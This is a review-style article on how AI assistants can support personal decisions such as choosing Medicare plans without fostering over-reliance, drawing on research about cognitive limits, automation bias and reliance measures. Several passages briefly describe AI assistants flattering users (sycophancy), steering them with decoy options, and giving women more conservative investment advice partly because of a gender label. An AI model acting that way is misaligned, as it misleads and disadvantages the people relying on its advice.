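# AI personal assistants for decision support: relieving human cognitive limits without over-reliance

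## Human cognitive limits, AI advice and what counts as over-reliance

An AI personal assistant is a generative AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that a person consults in ordinary language. It gives decision support when the person is weighing a decision that they still make themselves and could make differently.

Choosing health insurance is a typical case. Beneficiaries of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65, can take a private "Medicare Advantage" plan instead of the standard coverage, and can switch plans every autumn. Biniek, Freed and colleagues (2025), in *Medicare Beneficiaries Have 32 Medicare Advantage Prescription Drug Plans Available, on Average*, counted 39 such plans open to the average beneficiary for 2026, with or without drug coverage. KFF, the health policy research group behind that count, reports in *Medicare Advantage 2027 Spotlight* that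 the average beneficiary can choose from 27 plans of the two most common types that include drug coverage for 2027, down from 30 a year earlier.

A retired woman with a heart condition who wants to choose a good plan has to compare what each one charges when she falls ill, which drugs it covers, which doctors are in its network, and which treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. All of this can change from year to year. Comparing 39 plans on ten features means reading 390 entries and weighing them by a guess about how ill she will be. Biniek and colleagues report that most beneficiaries do not compare their options every year. People in focus groups often felt overwhelmed by the number of plans.

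### Why deciding is hard

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, gave the standard account of her problem in the 1950s. He argued that no real person has the time, information or computing power to survey every option and pick the best one, as economists then assumed. People reason sensibly within those limits, which he called bounded rationality. In practice they do what he called satisficing, which means they set a standard that is good enough, look through the options until one meets it, and stop. The retiree is satisficing if she takes the first plan that includes her cardiologist and costs under $50 a month. This is reasonable, because searching longer takes time and may gain her little. It goes wrong when her standard leaves out something that matters, such as whether the plan covers her heart medication.

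One of the tightest cognitive limits is working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. In 1956, George Miller put its span at about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. Someone comparing two plans on ten features cannot hold them all in mind, so she has to write things down or leave some features out.

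The amount of information is only part of the difficulty. In *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, a review of about a decade of experiments, Enke (2024) argues that trade-offs are hard even when there is very little to remember. One of his examples is a choice between a 30% chance of $120 and an 85% chance of $40. Most people will hesitate over it, even though it involves only four numbers and all of them are given. (The average payoffs are $36 and $34.) People simplify such problems. They approximate, so their choices shift less than they should when the facts change. They also judge an option against whatever is next to it, give too much weight to whatever stands out, reason by category, and avoid options they cannot evaluate.

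A monthly premium of zero is the most eye-catching number on a menu of Medicare Advantage drug plans, but it does little to help people tell the plans apart. By KFF's count, 68% of the plans for 2027 charge no premium beyond the one everybody pays for Medicare.

In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review of 120 articles, Baines, Dalal and colleagues express the hope that an AI adviser could serve as a "solution" to the cognitive and computational limits of the human mind. That hope is reasonable for the reading and the arithmetic, but less so for the rest of a decision. Enke cautions that some odd-looking choices are mistakes in processing information, while others reflect what people really want. The retiree may be willing to pay $600 a year more to keep a doctor she has known for twenty years. Software can work out the $600, but only she can say how much she minds losing the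 doctor.

### Does scarcity use up bandwidth?

Everyone has these limits, but the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued that people who are short of something, such as money or time, have the least capacity to spare, because their attention keeps returning to the shortage and less is left for everything else. They called this capacity bandwidth, meaning roughly the attention, working memory and self-control a person has available for making decisions at a given moment. In their best-known field study, published with Anandi Mani and Jiaying Zhao in 2013, Indian sugarcane farmers did worse on reasoning tests before the harvest, when they were short of money, than the same farmers did after it.

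If this is right, an assistant would help most where people are poorest or busiest, but the evidence has not held up well. *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value* (O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues, 2021) repeated 20 studies with two and a half times the original number of participants. The studies came from 198 articles that cited an early scarcity paper, narrowed to those whose experiments could run online. All 20 had originally reported a significant effect, but only four did so in the replication. The effect was smaller than the original in 16 of the 20 and pointed the other way in six. Even by a generous estimate, 11 of the original experiments had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size the replication found.

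In three of the four successful replications, the experimenters made people feel short of money and then gave them a financial or consumer decision. Choosing insurance is that kind of decision, so the idea may still apply to the retiree. But O'Donnell and colleagues found little sign that reminders of scarcity lower cognitive ability in general. They tested only online experiments, and they note that field studies like the one with the farmers are much harder to repeat. The journal later printed a *Correction for “Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value”* (2022), so the result of any single replication is best taken from the corrected version. One failed replication may not settle a question. FORRT's *Scarcity Frames Value*, a page in a public register of replications, lists one failure and one success for the 2015 study of that name.

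The related idea that self-control is a limited resource that runs down with use has also held up poorly. For that reason, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper that builds on the notion of bandwidth, distinguishes its version from that idea. The case for giving people an assistant can safely rest on the limits of attention and memory that everybody shares, but it should not rest on a claim that poverty or a full diary measurably impairs thinking.

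### Accepting too much

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define over-reliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or handing over a decision that the system should not be making. They treat over-reliance as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. Someone who distrusts an assistant may still follow its advice because an enrolment deadline is an hour away.

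Suppose an adviser is right 95 times in 100 and nothing distinguishes the five wrong answers from the rest. Following its advice every time may well be the best policy, but under this definition it still produces five cases of over-reliance. The cases worth preventing are those in which the person could have noticed the error. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one such case, in which a programmer accepts insecure code from a language model although she has the expertise to act differently.

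Much of what researchers know about such lapses comes from work on automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, the assistant lists the retiree's cardiologist as in the plan's network, and she enrols even though the insurer's own directory does not list the doctor. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The assistant's comparison might, for instance, leave out the rule that her heart drug needs advance approval, and she does not check for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that experiments on aviation and monitoring tasks found both errors with automated systems that did not use AI, and that evidence of the bias has since appeared in AI-assisted work, including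 medical diagnosis.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the older research in 2010 and explained both errors through attention. People watch a machine less closely than they should mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. An aid that is nearly always right gives them little reason to watch it, so they look elsewhere and miss its rare failures. In commission errors, a person may check only part of the other evidence, or check it and discount what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that instructions do not reliably prevent it. The small print under a chat window asking users to verify important answers is one such instruction.

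A later experiment fits their account. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

This is a problem for the idea of relieving cognitive limits with an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a task demands more processing than a person can manage, she may accept the model's output without checking it. The retiree wants help because she cannot read 39 plan documents, and for the same reason she is unlikely to read the one that would reveal a mistake.

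### Accepting too little

People also rely too little on advice. Psychologists have long run experiments in which someone makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. On average, people move less than halfway towards the adviser's estimate, although averaging the two would usually be more accurate. A common explanation is that they know the reasons behind their own estimate but can only guess at the adviser's.

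People are less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business school students would do, and let them choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts. People who had seen the model perform, including its errors, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

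People do not have a general dislike of machines. In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. The subject also matters. Baines and colleagues report that people tend to see AI advisers as more competent on technical and mathematical questions and human advisers as more competent on emotions. Timing may reconcile these findings, since Logg's participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail. The same retiree could then follow an assistant too readily in October, notice one wrong network listing, and ignore the assistant in November when it is right about her drugs.

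Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and someone can get better at one while getting worse at the other. For example, a warning that makes users suspicious of every answer will reduce over-reliance but may not improve their decisions.

### Offloading is something else

Heavy use of an assistant becomes over-reliance only when the person no longer controls the task. A shopping list saves its owner the work of remembering, and nobody thinks she has given anything up by writing one. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task. Bengio and colleagues use the term for delegating mental tasks to other systems or people. They note that it frees capacity for other things but may weaken the skills involved in the long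 term.

If the retiree has an assistant put all 39 plans into a table, then herself strikes out those without her cardiologist, checks the last three against the insurers' own documents and picks one, she has offloaded most of the labour but kept the decision. If she instead asks the assistant which plan to take and enrols in whatever it recommends, she has kept very little of the decision, which is close to what the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. She may still get a good plan, but relying on good advice can also do harm, because a person who never does a task herself can lose the ability to do it. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore treat long-term dependence as a separate problem, which can occur with or without over-reliance.

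The worry about outside aids dates back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Margondai and colleagues concede that writing, calculators and search engines did not cause the collapse people feared, but argue that AI assistants are different because each earlier tool replaced one bounded function and did not replace judgement. They offer a theory with no data of their own, though it is hard to dispute as a description of what an assistant can be asked to do.

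### What a generative assistant changes

The older research mostly concerned aids built for a single job, such as a cockpit alarm. The maker could test the aid on that job and publish how often it failed. A general assistant takes questions on any subject, and its error rate varies with the kind of question, so no single figure could describe it. Users normally see no error rate. Researchers have methods for estimating how sure a language model should be of an answer, but Ibrahim and colleagues judge this harder to do reliably than it was for earlier predictive systems.

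Unlike an alarm, an AI assistant gives reasons for its output in fluent prose, often with citations, and it states invented facts as confidently as true ones. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people come to mistake polish for reliability. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, makes errors harder to catch, because a wrong answer that matches what the user already believed gives her no reason to check it. An answer can also be right in four sentences and wrong in the fifth, so it is a mistake to accept or reject it whole.

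An answer can push someone towards a poor choice even if it contains no false statements. In *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines*, Liu (2025) imagines a student who asks for study resources and gets a free textbook, a reasonably priced course and an overpriced "platinum package" that adds little. The package makes the course look like the sensible middle option. Liu presents no experiments, but the decoy effect he relies on is well known from consumer research. He also argues that such effects can build up over a conversation because each reply adapts to the last.

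The evidence does not show that over-reliance accounts for a growing share of AI failures. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and counted those that all three labelled as over-reliance. The number rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, but the share stayed roughly steady, and the problem did not begin with chatbots. The database mostly contains failures that somebody noticed and published, so a poor choice of insurance plan made on AI advice would seldom appear there.

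The number of people exposed to AI advice has certainly grown. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than a tenth did. The figure covers every use, including homework and email, so it is only an upper limit on the number who ask for advice before a decision.

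## Deciding which part of a decision to give to the assistant

An assistant could read the plan documents for the retiree, calculate what each plan would cost her, ask her what she wants, recommend a plan, or enrol her in one. People have proposed all of these as ways to relieve human limits. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) recommends managing cognitive offloading rather than resisting it, and building assistants that prompt people to reflect as well as giving them answers. A designer who accepts this still has to decide what to offload, and the answer differs from one part of a decision to the next.

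### The stages of a decision

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied automation in settings such as cockpits and air traffic control, published a model with four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting on the choice. A machine can take over any stage, partly or fully. At the choosing stage, for instance, it might list every option, narrow the list to a few, suggest one, act once the person approves, or act without asking. The retiree faces a different limit at each stage.

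| Stage | Her task | What limits her |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Find the premiums, drug lists, doctors and approval rules of 39 plans | Time and attention |
| Analysing | Estimate what each plan would cost her in a healthy year and a bad one | Working memory, arithmetic and forecasting |
| Choosing | Decide whether keeping her cardiologist is worth $600 a year | The difficulty of trade-offs, and uncertainty about what she wants |
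| Acting | Enrol before the deadline and confirm that it worked | Remembering and following through |

Software has an obvious advantage in gathering and analysing information, but when it comes to choosing, the user has information that the software lacks. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens thought that a reliable machine could do much of the gathering and analysis. Where mistakes would have serious consequences, they advised designers to leave more of the choosing to people, who otherwise lose track of the situation, monitor the machine less closely and get out of practice. Carrying out the choice is often safe to automate if the user can undo the result, but an insurance enrolment may bind them for months.

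A chat assistant makes these boundaries easy to cross. A user who asks "Which plan should I take?" hands over three stages of the decision at once. Even an assistant that only gathers information affects the choice, because the user cannot pick a plan that it leaves out.

Some evidence suggests that it helps to support the stages of a decision separately. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, review their own experiments, including one on airline pilots deciding where to divert a flight. The pilots' main difficulty was collecting information from several sources. One tool recommended an airport, while another kept a table of nearby airports up to date and highlighted possible problems at each. Pilots over-relied on the AI less often with the table than with the recommendation, and took about as long to decide. They decided faster only with both tools,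 because they already understood the situation when they saw the recommendation and did not need to review it from scratch.

### Gathering more than anyone can read

Gathering looks like the safest stage to give away. The trouble is that somebody still has to make sense of whatever the machine finds.

In December 2023, the financial data company FactSet added a generative AI tool called Mercury to its platform at no extra charge. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, used the launch to study stock analysts, who write reports on companies and forecast their earnings. Their data, from January 2022 to October 2024, contain 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it covers. They compared how reports citing FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period.

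The FactSet reports drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis, and more of them came out within three days of an earnings announcement. But their forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to those of other analysts covering the same company. Accuracy fell mainly among analysts with little attention to spare, meaning those who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. The effect was weak or absent for the rest.

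The AI's information seems to have been good enough, but the analysts seem to have had trouble processing it. To test whether the information had become worse, Xue and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, to forecast earnings from the signals in the same reports, company accounts and earlier forecasts. The model's accuracy did not fall significantly for the FactSet reports after the launch, even for the busiest analysts.

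This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. The researchers could see that a report cited FactSet, but not whether its author had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the later reports may differ from the earlier ones in ways the statistical controls miss. The random forest was trained partly on data from later years, which no analyst has when making a forecast. By contrast, other researchers used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to show that access to AI improves analysts' accuracy. Xue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT mainly saved those analysts routine work, whereas Mercury gave its users more to read.

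If they are right, an assistant that returns a table of 390 entries saves the retiree the search but leaves her with most of the problem. It would help her more by removing every plan that doesn't cover her cardiologist and showing her the four or five that remain. But the assistant would then be analyzing information as well as gathering it, and a wrong network listing could remove the best plan before she sees it.

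### A partner in choosing

Help with choosing is more contentious, because a good choice depends on what the person wants. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, start from the facts that people make mistakes, even in decisions that matter greatly to them, and that different people want different things. They think existing policies cannot handle both facts at once.

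They write D for the choice a person actually makes and D* for the choice she would make if she had all the information she could feasibly get at the time and had thought it through carefully. Her error is D − D*. They then describe the usual approaches as assumptions about that error:

- Leaving people alone makes sense if the error is close to zero.
- Nudging, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, assumes that most people err in the same direction.
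- A conventional recommender system, which suggests what similar people chose, assumes that their errors cancel out.

None of these works well if people make large errors in different directions. For example, automatic pension enrolment pushes people to save more, including someone about to be evicted who may need to save less.

Ludwig and colleagues propose that algorithms should instead act as "thought partners" that bring each person closer to her own D*. They call this target reflective equilibrium, a term borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgement. Their version concerns only the outcome, so the retiree does not have to do all the reflecting herself, as long as she ends up with roughly the plan she would have chosen if she had.

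Their model is a pension programme called Save More Tomorrow, which Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004. A consultant offered to talk to 315 employees about their savings, and 286 were interested. He asked what they could manage before suggesting a figure. A single default would have treated everyone he met alike, but 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% agreed to start with their next pay rise and 16% made no increase.

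An algorithm could hold such conversations at any hour and for very little money. Ludwig and colleagues suggest it could also help with the choice itself by explaining what each option means, forecasting things people predict badly, such as their risk of losing a job, and pointing out common reasoning errors. One example is the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with a failing project because of money already spent. They also expect algorithms to adapt faster than regulators when companies find new ways to hide fees.

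The objection to nudging is fair, but part of it applies to assistants too. Ludwig and colleagues accept that no way of presenting options is neutral, and an assistant has to put some plan at the top of its list, which is a nudge. They also complain that people often comply with nudges mindlessly. Research on automation bias gives good reason to expect that people will follow a machine's advice in the same way.

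Ludwig and colleagues offer mostly indirect evidence that thought partners would improve choices. In New York City, 47% of people summoned to court for minor offences failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the confusing summons form, failures to appear fell by about 15%. Ludwig and colleagues had a language model rewrite the old form, and it produced a clear summary in a few seconds. They did the same with two credit card offers. They show that a model can write a clear explanation, but they report no trial in which people used one to decide.

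It is harder to know whether a choice has moved closer to D* at all. Ludwig and colleagues suggest a test, which they admit is imperfect. Designers would give a small random sample of users extra information and different framings, and if those users' choices stayed the same, the designers might assume the choices were well considered. But the retiree might hold firm because she has thought carefully, because she is stubborn, or because a flattering assistant has made her overconfident. And if two plans suit her equally well, a trivial remark could make her switch without any mistake on her part.

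Zhang and Reicherts describe an experiment that comes closer to a direct test. Participants chose exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like a share) to suit a given investor's profile. One assistant recommended funds. The other asked participants for their own plan and reasons, then commented on what they had written. With the second assistant, people built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades and seemed to feel that the decisions were more their own. They found the first assistant more useful for fresh ideas, though, and preferences were evenly split. Because the task specified the investor's goals, the experiment is better evidence about help with analysis than about helping people work out what they want.

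### What an assistant tells households to do

General-purpose assistants already advise people on money. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults for *AI Financial Advice*, and 48% said they had used AI for financial advice or information in the past three months. Respondents were also asked to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest.

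The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from the age of 22, with realistic pay changes, job losses and market swings. For each year of a simulated life, they took a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, changed its figures to fit the simulated person, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest, and the simulated person followed the advice exactly.

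The advice was mostly sensible. A third of the real respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone had passed $10,000 by age 30 and invested in shares, mainly through diversified funds, and the proportion in shares fell after about 45. This is broadly what economists recommend. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar results.

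The details of the advice were cruder. Multiples of ten per cent made up 31% of the recommended saving rates, and over 98% of retirement withdrawals were no more than 4% of a person's assets, a popular rule of thumb. When the simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half and recommended spending fell by a similar percentage, even though their savings could have covered much of the gap.

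The model's replies look more like nudges than like help from the thought partner that Ludwig and colleagues have in mind. Only 6% of respondents mentioned ready cash, but 84% of the replies did, mostly by recommending an emergency fund. That is good advice for most people. The model also had little information for giving more personal advice, since respondents described their finances in 43 words on average and only 34% gave a dollar amount. When the researchers wrote a much fuller prompt, the advice on spending improved and relied less on rules of thumb, although the model still rarely told people to rebalance their investments. A person who wants advice that fits her may therefore have to do more of the information gathering herself, since some of the most important information is about her.

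Some people are at a disadvantage when they ask AI for financial advice. Messages from respondents who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to 4.1% less wealth at 60 than messages from those who got them all right. Messages from respondents who had not used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth, or about $100,000, than messages from those who had. Women's messages led to 4.1% less wealth than men's. Each comparison used the same simulated incomes and market returns for both groups.

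To find out where the gender gap came from, Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that did not reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The recommended share of diversified stocks in a given year was 1.5 percentage points lower for women's messages labelled as female than for men's messages labelled as male. About two-thirds of that difference came from what women wrote and a third from the label alone. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that the researchers think the label may prompt a reasonable guess about the user's circumstances, which the model could state openly, or may trigger a bias learned in training. Less wealth at 60 is not always a worse result, because someone who hates risk may be right to own fewer shares. But the assistant should learn a woman's attitude to risk by asking her, not infer it from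 her sex.

Users also get different advice by chance. When the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended annual spending typically varied by $3,220 (the median standard deviation) and the recommended share of wealth in stocks by 6.5 percentage points. A user who asks only once cannot see this variation.

All these results describe what would happen if people followed the advice exactly. Choukhmane and colleagues did not measure whether anyone does.

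### Expecting the assistant to choose as you would

People who let an assistant choose for them need a fair idea of how it will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) tested whether people have one. They paid participants to make choices in nine problems involving risk, waiting for money, sharing money with others and strategic games. Participants then predicted what GPT-4o had chosen when told to decide on behalf of a busy human user, and earned a bonus for coming close to its average choice.

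In every problem, participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to expect the model to share their tastes, so someone who avoided risk, for example, would expect it to be cautious. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted any better.

He and colleagues show why this matters with a simple mathematical model in which a person can put effort into studying a problem, fall back on a default choice, or let the AI decide. Her loss is the square of the distance between the choice made and her ideal one. Suppose she loses 100 points on average with the default, and the AI misses her ideal by 21 units, a loss of 441 points. If she believes it misses by only half that distance, she expects to lose about 110 points and doesn't use it. Now suppose a new version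 misses by 19 units. The true loss is 361 points, but she expects about 90, so she starts using the AI whenever studying the problem would take more than 90 points of effort, and she ends up worse off than she was before the AI improved.

In this model, people with somewhat unusual tastes are at particular risk because they overestimate how well the AI's choice will suit them, whereas people with very unusual tastes can tell that it will not and decide for themselves.

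The experiment measured predictions, so the claim that people hand over too many decisions comes from the theoretical model, not from observed behaviour. GPT-4o also had no information about the participants. An assistant that remembers its user could match her tastes better, but He et al. argue that she would still make the same mistake about anything it lacks information on. The retiree, for example, might assume that the assistant gives as much weight to a familiar doctor as she does, and so never mention him.

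### When the pair beats the better of the two

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone, as supporters of decision support usually hope. On average, the pairs did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

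Whether pairing a person with an AI helped depended on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the pair tended to beat either one working alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the pair 69%. One likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong.

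These figures are probably out of date. The experiments mostly involved older systems and tasks with a correct answer, and AI has since become better than people at many more such tasks. That would tend to make the pattern more common, since a person adds least where the AI is already better. Hardly any of the experiments tried dividing a task so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at.

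### When checking pays

Checking takes time, which is what she was short of to begin with. A made-up example shows when it is worth it. Suppose the assistant takes 5 minutes and checking its advice takes another 20. Unchecked advice is wrong 8% of the time and checked advice 2%. Let L be the cost of an undetected error in minutes, with any money converted at whatever an hour is worth to her. The expected costs are:

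- Follow the advice unchecked: 5 + 0.08L
- Check it first: 25 + 0.02L

Checking adds 20 minutes to each decision and prevents six errors in every hundred decisions. It is worthwhile when an undetected error would be worse for the user than losing about 333 minutes (20 ÷ 0.06), or five and a half hours. A poor choice of restaurant is less serious than that. A plan that wastes $600 is equivalent to losing 30 hours if she values her time at $20 an hour, so she should check the plan.

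She could also decide without the assistant, which takes 60 minutes. If she would be wrong at least 2% of the time, checked advice is better than deciding alone because it is quicker and at least as accurate. Even if she never made a mistake, deciding alone would be better only if a wrong decision would lose her more than 1,750 minutes (35 / 0.02), or about 29 hours. The table assumes that she is wrong 5% of the time and gives the expected time for each option in minutes, including time lost to errors.

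| Cost of an undetected error | Follow unchecked | Check first | Decide unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 26 | 63 |
| 333 | 32 | 32 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 45 | 110 |
| 3,000 | 245 | 85 | 210 |

In the last row, deciding alone is better than following the assistant without checking. With these figures, this is true when an error wastes more than about 1,833 minutes. Someone who knows she will not check should therefore make the most serious decisions herself.

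Checking is worthwhile when an error would lose her more time than the break-even point, which is the time a check takes divided by the drop in the error rate. If a clear explanation cut the check to 5 minutes, the break-even point would be about 83 minutes. If she were tired and her check only cut errors from 8% to 6%, it would be 1,000 minutes. Overestimating the assistant also raises her estimate of the break-even point. If she believes the assistant is wrong 4% of the time when the true figure is 8%, she will put the break-even point at 1,000 minutes and skip checks worth making. A more accurate assistant does justify less checking. If a check cut errors from 2% to 0.5%, the break-even point would be about 1,333 minutes.

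She can also check only some of what the assistant tells her. Looking up one cardiologist in the insurer's own directory might take 3 minutes. If wrong network listings account for two of the eight errors in every hundred, and the directory reveals all of them, that check saves time on average whenever such an error would waste more than 150 minutes of her time.

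## Measuring whether people rely on advice well

The break-even calculations for checking advice used invented error rates. Getting real rates means counting how often people follow an assistant when it is wrong and how often they ignore it when it is right. Without those counts, the claim that people trust assistants too much is only an impression.

### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

Insurers sort the drugs that a plan covers into price tiers, often five of them. Suppose a counsellor who helps people choose Medicare plans has to name the tier of 100 drugs. From memory she gets 70 right. An assistant gets 80 right. When she works with the assistant and sees its answer each time, her decisions fall into four groups:

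| Assistant's answer | She follows it | She rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Two rates come out of this table:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%
- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice = 4 ÷ 80 = 5%

She also gets eight of the 16 rejected cases right, which brings her score to 84. All eight are among the 12 cases where she rejected a wrong answer, because each drug has only one tier and rejecting the right one leaves her wrong.

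A colleague who follows the assistant every time scores 80, with an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of zero. That takes no thought, so the counsellor's judgement helps only if she scores more than 80. She does, because she gains eight correct answers by rejecting bad advice and loses only four by rejecting good advice. If she lost nine, the office would do better to let the assistant answer alone.

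### What the person thought first

The table does not separate cases where the assistant changed her mind from cases where she already agreed with it. To avoid this problem, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of people who overrate their own ability, measures appropriate reliance only where the person's first answer differs from the advice. Identifying those cases requires the sequence used in older advice experiments, in which the person gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

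Max Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on that sequence in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions, which in words are:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, the share in which the final answer is right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, the share in which the final answer is right.

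If the counsellor's mistakes have nothing to do with the assistant's, her 100 drugs might divide like this:

| Her first answer | Assistant's answer | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |

When she is wrong and the assistant is right, she switches to its answer in 20 of 24 cases, so her relative AI reliance is 83%. When she is right and the assistant is wrong, she keeps her answer in 8 of 14 cases, so her relative self-reliance is 57%. She started with 70 right answers, gained 20 and lost 6, so she scores 84. The colleague who always follows the advice gains 24 and loses 14, for a score of 80. Somebody with perfect discernment would gain 24, lose none and score 94.

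*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, reports that Schemmer's team counted reliance as appropriate when the two values combined were high enough for the person and the AI together to outperform either one alone. The counsellor has to beat 80, so her corrections and the right answers she keeps must add up to more than 24, and they add up to 28. If right advice corrected her in only half of the 24 cases where it could, she would need to keep her right answer in at least 13 of the 14 cases where the advice was wrong.

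Which cases she and the assistant each got wrong matters as much as how she responded to its advice. If the assistant had been wrong only on drugs that she also got wrong, she would have had no correct answers to keep when its advice was wrong. Relative self-reliance would then have a denominator of zero, and she could have done no better than to follow the advice every time.

### When the answer is a number

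People seldom accept or reject an estimate outright. They move part of the way. Weight of advice expresses how far:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the retiree guesses that a plan will cost her $2,000 next year, the assistant estimates $3,000, and she settles on $2,300, her weight of advice is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3. A value of zero means she ignored the advice, and a value of one means she adopted it. A negative value means she moved away from the advice, and a value above one means she overshot it.

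The measure works for quantities such as costs, dates and probabilities, but not for a choice between named plans. It is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) add in *Stuck on Suggestions* that researchers often clip values below zero or above one, which can hide strong reactions. The formula also leaves out the true answer, so it can't show whether someone gave the advice the right weight. The retiree's 0.3 was too much if the plan really costs $2,100, but far too little if it costs $2,900.

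Rosbach and colleagues put the weight people usually give to advice in experiments at about 0.3, below the 0.5 that makes sense when the person and the adviser are equally accurate and make unrelated errors.

### Good advice left unused

People might be right to hold back from using advice if they could not tell good advisers from bad ones. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. In the first of two experiments, 46 people watched a cloud of dots for half a second, judged which way some of them were drifting, and said how confident they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. Each person did 54 rounds with each of seven advisers, who differed in accuracy, in average confidence, and in how well their confidence tracked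 their accuracy.

Advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51%. But the average weight of advice was only 0.36, even though the advisers were on average about as accurate as the participants. The largest shortfall came with the adviser who was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant. Participants gained 16 points from this adviser's advice but still finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better to copy it every time.

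Zonca and colleagues also built a statistical model to calculate the best final answer from what the participant could know at that moment: both answers, both confidence ratings, and the track records so far. With the most accurate adviser, the model scored 12 points higher than the participants. This is a fairer target than the counsellor's 94, which she would reach only if she could tell every wrong answer from every right one.

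The participants had noticed which adviser was best, rating it about 10 points more accurate than themselves. In the second experiment, the researchers told another 43 people their own accuracy and the advisers' in advance, but the same errors persisted. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes people who accept that an adviser knows more in general but keep making an exception for the case at hand. Participants also gave extra weight to advisers who sounded more confident on average, whether or not those advisers were more accurate.

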